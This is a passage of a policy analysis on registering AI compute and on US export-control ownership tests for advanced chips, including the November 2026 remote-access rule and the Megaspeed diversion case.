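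Rehman also objected to the deadline for the main requirement, which had grown from 180 days in the original bill to one year.

The bill's central requirement concerns the location of chips, so it doesn't depend on who owns them. If a Chinese company secretly bought Chipco, or a Chinese developer rented its chips, every chip would still report the same location.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who files | What triggers an entry | Who checks | Who may look | Ownership or control test |
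|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register discussed by Sastry and colleagues | Chipmakers, sellers and resellers | A transfer of chips | Auditors | Left open | None |
| OHGOOD | Chipmakers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies | Manufacture, sale, rental or loss | National regulators, with random samples | The public, by default | True owners, with no set percentage |
| Egan and Heim | Cloud companies | A customer nears the threshold | A new unit in Commerce | The cloud company, and the government in high-risk cases | Substantial control or 25% |
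| Heim and colleagues | Cloud companies | Very large use, or a suspected violation | Regulators, with spot checks | The cloud company, and regulators when the law allows | Beneficial owners, with no set percentage |
| Cluster reports under the 2023 order | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | A cluster above the threshold | No set method | The US government | None |
| 2024 cloud rule | American cloud companies and resellers | A foreign customer's account or large training run | Commerce | The cloud company and Commerce | Substantial control or 25% |
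| Chip Security Act | Exporters | A location check, or evidence of diversion | Commerce | Exporters and the US government | None in the location requirement |

The schemes with a clear ownership test apply it to cloud customers, and none has a percentage test for the owners of the chips. A government that wanted to identify the beneficial owners of both Chipco and the developer would have to combine a register with customer checks.

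### A sample record for Chipco's cluster

Such a combined record could build on the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, an open format for ownership data that the non-profit Open Ownership maintains. The standard has separate records for companies, people and the relationships between them. Each relationship record lists a company, a party with an interest in it, and the type, size and dates of that interest.

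The table below fills in these fields for Chipco and adds others for its compute. The names and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | | |
| Company | Chipco, registered in Delaware, with its state file number and legal entity identifier | Chipco |
| Interested party | Alder Fund | Chipco |
| Interest | Shareholding, direct, 100%, from 2 March 2026 | Chipco |
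| Interested party | Ruth Okafor, founder of the firm that manages Alder Fund | The management firm |
| Interest | Other influence or control, indirect, from 2 March 2026. Beneficial owner: yes | The management firm |
| **Compute** | | |
| Capacity | 50,000 H100 chips, or 50,000 H100-equivalents | Chipco and the operator |
| Site | Street address, and the landlord's name | The operator |
| Operator | Birchline Compute, lease of all the chips, 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031 | Chipco and the operator |
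| Cloud tenant | Northgate Cloud, all capacity, 1 May 2026 to 30 April 2029 | The operator and the tenant |
| User | Tern AI, all capacity, 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027, 90 days' notice. Tenant may move it to other chips: no | The tenant and the developer |
| Lenders' rights | May take and sell the chips after a missed payment | Chipco and the lenders |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026 | Whoever runs the register |

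No single company could fill in the whole record, since Chipco and Tern AI might not know of each other. The register would therefore need separate filings from Chipco, the operator and the cloud tenant, each with the same identifier for the cluster.

The standard already has codes for contractual rights and for the use of assets, so Chipco's lease to Birchline would fit fairly well. The lenders' claim would fit too, as a conditional right. But these codes describe an interest in a company. Northgate rents from Birchline and has no relationship with Chipco. Recording Northgate as having an interest in Birchline would wrongly suggest that it had some power over Birchline's whole business. The cluster needs its own record, to which every party's rights can be linked.

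If Northgate gave the capacity to a rival of Tern AI, only the user row would change. A sale of Chipco by Alder Fund would change only the ownership rows.

The dates would also help with clusters that change hands quickly. A researcher could find out who had used the chips in July by looking up the entries that covered that month, even if all of those companies had since left.

### Are chips easier to register than company shares?

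AI chips are in some ways easier to track than companies. Anyone can form a company with a form and a small fee, and a person who wants to hide an asset can put it behind ten of them. Advanced AI chips are much harder to create, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS. A register could therefore start with a few companies' production records.

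Those records could also be used to check whether the chip register is complete. If manufacturers reported 10 million chips and registered owners could account for only 9.4 million, the register would be missing 600,000. Company registers can't be checked this way because they have no equivalent total. If a company register lists only people who own at least a quarter of a company, a missing name could mean that someone has lied or that nobody owns that much.

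The value and visibility of chips also make a compute registry more practical. Five thousand chips at $40,000 each are worth $200 million, so the cost of registering them is trivial by comparison. An inspector can also visit a data center and count the machines, which isn't possible at a shell company's address.

Renting is the main difficulty, because the owner of a chip can give its use to one customer in the morning and another in the afternoon, whereas a shareholder usually keeps the votes along with the shares. OHGOOD's weekly deadline would suit a four-year lease but be unworkable for hourly rentals. Recording every short rental would also fill the register with entries of little interest. It would probably be better to record long contracts for named clusters, and to total each customer's on-demand use and report it only above a threshold.

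### Objections to a compute register

Companies would object to revealing trade secrets. From the sample record, a competitor could learn how much compute Tern AI has, when its contract ends and how little notice Northgate must give, which would help it outbid Tern AI. Sastry and colleagues worried about a regulator that held such information on every leading developer. It would be an obvious target for spies, and an employee who left to join one developer would know a lot about the others.

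The register could publish the owner and approximate capacity, and keep contract dates and users confidential. Egan and Heim's approach would keep more information confidential, because most customer records would never leave the cloud company. But then nobody could add up a developer's use across several clouds. That might be acceptable for enforcing a safety rule on single training runs, but not for measuring concentration, which requires totals for the whole market.

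A public register could also help thieves and hostile states choose targets. Thieves might combine records of chip sales with public data on ships and aircraft to find a valuable shipment. A hostile state could learn which buildings matter most to a country's AI industry.

This objection is fairly weak for the largest sites, since Epoch AI's public data already cover dozens of them. The locations of nuclear reactors are also public. The objection is stronger for small or secret sites and for chips in transit. A register could publish sales after a delay and give locations only by region, while inspectors kept the exact addresses.

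The objection about **state misuse** is harder to answer. A government that knows every large user of compute, and can order cloud companies to cut users off, could use these powers against a developer it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues asked how corrupt or oppressive officials might exploit a register, and thought such questions needed answers before anyone built one. A high threshold would protect ordinary people, very few of whom rent $50 million of computing, but not an AI company that had criticised the government.

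Heim and colleagues suggested formal rules for when a cloud company may cut off a customer, and a right of appeal. These would help in a country with independent courts. An international register would also include governments of countries without such courts, which is a good reason to separate the power to see an entry from the power to act on it.

The **cost to small firms** depends mostly on the threshold. The 2024 cloud rule would have covered foreign customers who rented even a single server, and critics said it would harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below their threshold or far above it, so few small firms would be checked. Checking everyone can be very expensive. By one estimate, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

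OHGOOD's deposit could burden a new company more than the paperwork would. If manufacturers passed the deposit on to buyers, a start-up that bought 1,000 chips for $40 million would have another $2 million tied up for as long as five years. Google could easily afford this, so the deposit might increase the concentration that a register is supposed to reveal.

Finally, some chips would never enter the register, because millions are already in use and their owners might not come forward. But if the world's stock of AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, compute sold before the register opened would fall to about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two.

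The register would continue to miss Chinese-made chips unless China joined, and China would have little reason to help the United States enforce export controls. Smugglers would also keep their purchases out of the register, though it would at least show the last company that reported having the chips.

A register that recorded only the buyer of each chip would list a front company as the owner, rather than whoever controls it. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. To find Huawei, someone would have had to check who controlled those companies before the chips left the factory.

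## Ownership tests in United States rules on AI chips

US export rules require some sellers of AI chips to find out who owns or controls the buyer. Since 2023 BIS has applied a test based on where the buyer's corporate group has its headquarters. In September 2025 it added a test based on share ownership, but suspended it six weeks later. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the headquarters test to companies that only rent the chips.

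### The headquarters test

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A restriction based only on destination is easy to avoid, because a Chinese company can order through a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country in "Group D:5", which includes China.

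Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

If a Chinese AI company's Dutch subsidiary orders 500 H100s for a data center in Amsterdam, the seller needs a license because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, even though the chips are going to an American ally.

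The parent's location could also reverse the likely outcome of a license application. BIS presumed approval for sales to some other countries that the 2023 rule covered. If the buyer's parent was in Group D:5 or Macau, BIS presumed denial, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*.

In 2025 it became unclear whether the test still applied. In January, BIS moved the test for the more powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty.

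BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The test still applied everywhere outside the United States, but genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

#### Who counts as an ultimate parent?

The guidance doesn't define "ultimate parent company". This hardly matters for a subsidiary with one owner, but it matters a lot if a Chinese group and a Japanese fund each own half of a cloud company, or if the Chinese group owns 40% and thousands of small investors own the rest.

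Under a majority test, neither case would have a parent. Under the Federal Reserve's test, which requires only 25% of the votes, the Chinese group would have control in both. An accountant would look for the company that consolidates the cloud company in its financial statements. An exporter that chose the wrong test could ship chips without a required license.

The wording also refers to a parent *company*. If a Chinese billionaire personally owned a cloud company headquartered in Tokyo, that company would have no parent company, so the headquarters test might not apply. A beneficial ownership register would name the billionaire. The headquarters test works well for a Chinese state-owned group, though, because it traces the group directly to China.

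### The 50% test for companies on the Entity List

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that the agency considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to sell them many American goods. The list began in 1997 as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

For a long time, a listing covered a company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS noticed. BIS kept publishing rules to add such subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, was meant to end this cycle by covering them automatically.

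Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company is subject to Entity List restrictions if listed companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company they own. The rule applies the same tests to ownership by companies on a separate list of military users and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

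BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, so exporters add up stakes and trace ownership through chains of companies the same way under both rules. BIS reasoned that exporters already had to do this analysis for sanctions and would find a matching standard easier. It also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

Like the Treasury's rule, the BIS rule counts ownership but not control. But BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a "red flag" that the exporter has to investigate further before selling. BIS can also add such a company to the list by name.

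Restrictions pass only downward, from a listed company to the companies it owns. If BIS lists one subsidiary of a Chinese group, the rule doesn't extend the listing to the subsidiary's parent or to the parent's other businesses. However, Paul Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* advises exporters to be more careful with parents of listed companies.

The rule also covers only companies outside the United States, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions*. A listed company could own all of a Delaware company without bringing it under the rule.

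These gaps matter less for AI chips than for other goods because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, even if no company in the group is on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would add the most coverage for companies with no obvious parent, such as a Japanese cloud company in which five Chinese companies on the Entity List each held 10%.

#### What happens if the exporter can't find the percentage

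An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer must find out how much it owns. If the exporter can't, it must apply for a license or find an exception that covers the sale. Exporters are also strictly liable, so BIS can penalise an exporter that never learned about the listed owner.

The Affiliates Rule gives buyers a much stronger reason to disclose their owners than most company registers do. A buyer with a known listed shareholder and an unclear ownership chart could lose the sale, while a company that files a vague entry with a register can usually carry on trading.

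Finding the ownership percentage can be difficult. BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer name every restricted company, and suggested commercial services that already trace 50% ownership for sanctions. But Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) says no commercial tool can add up stakes held by parties on different lists. It also warns that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies from collecting the ownership data that BIS wants.

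The GDPR is probably the smaller obstacle, because it protects information about people and most of the owners in such a chain are companies. Chinese law could matter more, since many of the relevant records are in China.

#### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. On 1 November, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). The suspension began on 10 November.

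Exporters went back to the older standard, under which a separate subsidiary is normally unrestricted unless BIS lists it. They still have to look for signs that a subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*.

In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and said it had not considered the public comments on the rule when deciding. The Affiliates Rule has therefore been in force for only six weeks. A temporary license allowed some sales to half-owned companies throughout that period, and there is almost no evidence about how well the rule works.

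### The 2026 rule on remote access

Both tests concerned companies that received chips or other goods. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules didn't cover cloud computing. So a Chinese developer that could not buy H100s for a data center in Japan could still rent them from a Japanese company that had bought them.

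Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies covered by the headquarters test. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

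The restriction depends on where the customer's parent is, so it can apply to a Japanese data center with only Japanese owners. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so an operator can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

The rule is aimed at data centers abroad and probably would not cover the shed outside an American town, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports. In the examples below, the shed is therefore in Japan.

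#### Changes after the chips arrive

Suppose the data center's operator at first serves only Japanese hospitals, then two years later rents 2,000 H100s to a developer in Shanghai. The rental requires a license even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data center's owner, its operator or someone else, must get the license. This applies even to a company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

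A check at the time of sale would have missed this change. A continuing duty can catch it, but only if the party with that duty learns of the change. Chipco may never hear about the Shanghai developer, so in practice the operator would have to do the checking.

Data centers that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

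#### Checking customers' owners

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Group D:5 or Macau.

This duty is wider than the test for needing a license. It covers minority stakes, control without shares and seemingly individuals as well as companies. A data center might therefore have to find out that a Chinese investor owned 20% of a customer, then conclude that no license was needed because the customer's ultimate parent was Japanese. The information could still be useful later if the investor bought more shares.

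#### The exemption for recommender systems

No license is needed for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop or social media company uses to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. For example, a Chinese shopping site could rent thousands of chips in Japan to recommend products without a license.

To rely on the exemption, a data center has to know both who the customer is and what the chips are used for. An ownership record doesn't show what the chips are used for, since the same customer could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night.

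### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The remote-access restriction applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

*990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP*

It does about twice as many 8-bit operations, so the result is the same at that precision. The threshold is then:

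*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5 H100s*

So 759 H100s are just below the threshold, at 11,992,200 TPP, and 760 are just above it, at 12,008,000. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so about 330 of them would be enough to exceed the threshold.

This is a low threshold. At $40,000 each, 760 H100s would cost about $30 million and make up 1.5% of the shed's 50,000 chips. Running for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the amount that triggered a report under President Biden's 2023 order. The new rule can therefore affect customers far too small to train a leading model.

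According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the computing that a data center supplies to all such customers combined. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would apparently put a site over the threshold.

Capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Osaka and another 500 in Tokyo. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and a license is required.

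Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. The firm also suggested that companies comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

A Chinese developer could respond by renting 700 chips at each of five unlinked sites, for a total of 3,500. Those chips would be awkward to use for one large training run, because chips working on the same job have to exchange data constantly. They would be much more useful for running a finished model for customers, since each site can handle requests independently. The rule is meant to limit both activities, but it is probably better at limiting training.

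### Three customers for the same chips

Suppose three companies headquartered in Japan each want 2,000 H100s to train a language model. Each order would total 31.6 million TPP, well above the threshold. The table shows how each test would apply, assuming for the Affiliates Rule that it is back in force and that the Chinese group is on the Entity List.

| Customer | Headquarters test, if it buys the chips | Affiliates Rule | Remote-access rule, if it rents them |
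|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary that a Chinese group wholly owns | License needed | Covered | License needed |
| Company in which a Chinese group owns 45% | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent | Not covered, but a red flag | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent |
| Independent reseller whose only client is in Shanghai | No license needed if the reseller is the real buyer | Not covered | License needed if the supplier or data center knows about the client |

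The subsidiary is the easiest case because its ultimate parent is in China under any sensible definition. The only difficulty is finding the parent. If three holding companies in different countries stood between it and the subsidiary, the data center would need reliable records for each of them.

Whether a license is necessary for the 45% company depends on its other shareholders. If a Japanese company owns the remaining 55%, that company is presumably the parent, and no license is necessary. If the 55% is spread among small investors, BIS might treat the Chinese group as the ultimate parent, but the May 2026 guidance doesn't settle this.

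The Affiliates Rule gives a clearer answer here, though not always a better one. A listed company's 45% stake in a business does not trigger the rule, however much power comes with it. If another listed company bought 5%, the total would reach 50% and the rule would apply, even if the new shareholder took no interest in how the business was run.

The 45% case is also the easiest to arrange. A Chinese group with 51% could sell six percentage points to a friendly investor and keep its influence through contracts or board seats. The data center operator has a duty to look into ownership and control, so it should find the remaining stake. A cautious operator might then apply for a license or turn the customer away, but a less cautious one could argue that the group was no longer the parent.

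**The reseller** has no Chinese owner, so a trace of its shares would end with its Japanese founder. Before November 2026, it could legally have rented all 2,000 chips and passed them on to the Shanghai developer. The new rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a license is now required even though the data center has no contract with the developer.

It is hard to prove who the client is. The data center's operator sees only a Japanese customer, and the contract between the reseller and the developer is private. A careful operator could require the reseller to name its large clients, and could watch for warning signs such as every connection coming from Shanghai. A reseller willing to lie might still pass these checks, especially if it also had a few small Japanese clients.

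### Five more countries, and an exemption for American groups

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert them. US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

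The requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided somebody files reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. BIS has published instructions for the reports but warns that they may change.

Here an ownership test makes an export easier. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can receive chips without this license, while a Malaysian company building a data center nearby needs one. But having a US parent doesn't remove the limits on remote access, so Microsoft's subsidiary would still need a license to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

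The exemption could be hard to apply to a cluster with several parties. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". In an ordinary purchase, the same company receives and uses the chips. But an American vehicle like Chipco could receive 50,000 chips in Malaysia and lease them all to a Malaysian operator. The exemption would then apply to a cluster that no American company ran if BIS looked only at the vehicle, whereas the chips would need a license if BIS looked at the operator.

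### The government's reasons and the reaction

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It calls the rule a "logical extension" of the existing limits on shipping chips. This is reasonable, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar point in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which called the rule an important step.

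BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS still has to answer exporters' questions and decide on their applications, so it may have to interpret wording that other agencies wrote.

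BIS also issued the rule without first asking for public comments, as Johnson noted. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies to them.

Morrison Foerster objected to the rule's statements on the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese remote users, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice when they rented chips to Chinese customers could now worry that these statements expose them to penalties.

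Enforcement abroad may depend mainly on how many more American chips an operator wants. BIS can refuse future exports to a Japanese data center that ignores the rule, which is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or replace its machines. It is a weaker threat to a reseller that plans to rent out one cluster for three years and then close. BIS can also pressure governments, and has said it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

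## The Megaspeed case as a test of ownership tracing

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit. The US government suspects some of the chips went on to China, and added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026. Nobody has reported criminal charges against the company.

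Megaspeed had changed hands at least twice by the end of 2023. Most of the evidence that China controls it is about who used to own it and who ran it, which makes it a difficult case for tests based on current shareholdings.

### The ownership trail

Megaspeed's ownership traces back to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) says that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* dates Megaspeed's creation to 2023, when 7Road spun it off. Both accounts can be true if 7Road gave an existing company a new owner and a new business.

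Thairath Online, retelling an investigation by Bloomberg, gives the next steps:

1. The shares passed from 7Road to Huang Le Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is another name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive.
2. In November 2023 they passed to a shell company belonging to a man named Tan Yong Pong.
3. Four days later, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner.

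A trace of current shares therefore ends with Tan. US investigators are examining the ownership structure, but nothing reported so far shows that Tan holds the shares for anyone else.

Megaspeed's link to the Chinese state is older. In a TIME investigation, *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed through a web of companies to "historical Chinese state investment". The New York Times had already reported that 7Road, a former owner of Megaspeed, had ties to state-backed investors. Tracing Megaspeed to the state through 7Road therefore relies on a former owner and that owner's investors, some of whom may also have sold their shares.

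Each retelling can make such a link sound stronger. Senator Tom Cotton called 7Road "Chinese government-owned" in a letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). But EMIS, a business data service, lists stakes of 15.62% and 12.81% in 7Road and hides the holders' names from non-subscribers. If those are the two largest stakes, no shareholder reaches 25%, and the state could own most of 7Road only through several smaller stakes.

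Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed is clearer than her shareholding. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes her as the company's former chief executive and chairperson and "one of the key controllers". Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning.

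CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) goes further and calls her the controlling shareholder, which conflicts with the reported transfer to Tan three years earlier. The ministry's wording is consistent with either account.

Other links are weaker still. According to Crypto News Navigator, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, investigators found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. The shared branding could indicate a common owner or just a business partnership.

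### Did the chips reach China?

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

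According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the Entity List rule bases the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, without stating that any diversion took place.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". The joint statement describes a criminal investigation that is still open, so it doesn't support this. Megaspeed has since started an internal investigation and says that Huang left in August 2025.

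Singapore's police are conducting a narrower investigation into whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers and shipped them to Malaysia. In February 2026 the police concluded there was not enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

The most concrete evidence of chips in China comes from loan documents. Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged Nvidia equipment as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The loan filing gave the serial number of a rack of Blackwell chips, which require a US license to ship to China. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

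These filings are good evidence that restricted chips are in Shanghai, but not that Megaspeed sent them. Nvidia could presumably use the serial number to find the rack's first buyer. Shanghai Kezhan's parent is in Tokyo, so tracing its owners would have led to Japan.

Megaspeed's accounts are also suggestive. *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Singapore records, reported by Hong Kong media, showing that the company's assets grew from $75 in 2022 to nearly $3 billion in 2024. It had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about 1/800 of what it spent on imports.

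Somebody else must have paid for most of the chips, possibly a hidden owner, a lender or a customer. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia, so such prepayments would not show that any chips had been smuggled.

### Running the tests on Megaspeed

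An accurate register with a 25% ownership threshold would have named Tan from November 2023, and probably Huang while her company held the shares. Neither name would have pointed to the Chinese state. While 7Road was the owner, the result would have depended on 7Road's shareholders.

**The 50% chain test** applies only if an owner is already on a restricted list, and there is no report that 7Road or Tan's company was on one. The Affiliates Rule was also in force only from late September to early November 2025, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

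The rule could matter more from now on. BIS listed Megaspeed's parent company as well as its subsidiaries, according to AFP's account in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). If the suspension ends, the rule will also cover any other foreign company in which these companies own at least half.

The **ultimate parent's headquarters** test took effect on 17 November 2023. It would have required a BIS license for sales to a subsidiary of 7Road, but 7Road had apparently given up its shares by then. The change of owner in the same month may be a coincidence, but it would have been a good reason to ask more questions.

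An exporter could also have asked where Megaspeed was actually headquartered. Huang lived in Hong Kong and was not based in Singapore. If the managers made their decisions in China, the Singapore address would have been weak evidence of where the headquarters was. The exporter could have checked the directors' addresses at any time from 2023.

The **control by other means** test would have worked best, because Huang ran the company regardless of who held the shares. A seller that asked for the names of the chief executive and chairperson could have found her long before the police interviewed her in June 2025. But this would have identified her only as a Hong Kong businesswoman, and an official would have needed separate evidence that she acted for the Chinese state.

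### Two California companies with Chinese parents

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners. The US government accuses neither company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

*Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes RiCloud AI, in San Jose, as a unit of Yuxing InfoTech, a company based in Shenzhen. Based on company filings, RiCloud's ultimate parent therefore appears to be in China. But the headquarters test applies only to exports, and a sale from Nvidia to a company in California isn't an export. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Nvidia's filings count such sales as domestic. FinCEN's register doesn't help either, because it exempts companies formed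 in the United States.

RiCloud recently agreed to lease $120 million of servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. At that rate, the company's profits would take almost 200 years to cover the lease. The company may have investors or customers, but a careful regulator would want to know who will use the servers, which none of the ownership tests on RiCloud would reveal.

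The other company, Aivres, has exported $3 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to Southeast Asia since 2024. Deutscher calls it a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* describes a more complicated structure, in which a Chinese state company on the list owns a third of Aivres through Aivres's parent.

The chain meets the 50% test if the direct parent is on the list. If only the state company is listed, its one-third stake exceeds the 25% threshold but not the 50% one. The Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres in either case, because it excludes American companies.

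Culper Research, the source of the one-third figure, profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its conclusions warrant some caution. It also reported that Aivres supplied about $4 billion of the $4.6 billion in hardware imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The $4 billion is more than Deutscher's figure for all of Aivres's exports to the region, so probably at least one of the two figures is incomplete or they cover different periods.

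If Culper is roughly right, a company with a Chinese parent sold most of these servers to one that used to have a Chinese parent. The export tests apply to the recipient of the chips, so the seller's ownership made no difference.

### SoftBank and SkyVault AI

SkyVault AI is a young data center company whose leaders include a former Megaspeed executive. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought SkyVault's US entity earlier in 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm*.

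Too few facts are available to run most of the tests. SkyVault's ownership shares before the sale are not public, so it is unclear whether a 25% or 50% test would have flagged it. If SoftBank bought the whole entity, its ultimate parent is now in Tokyo.

The reported link to Megaspeed is one person's former job. To show control by other means, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a contract with Megaspeed or a right to appoint directors. SoftBank bought only the US entity, so the investigator would also have to check which SkyVault company was involved in any deal.

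### Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore

The US added Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List alongside Megaspeed. Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, though the listing rule doesn't name its parent. Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping business Lazada lease, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).

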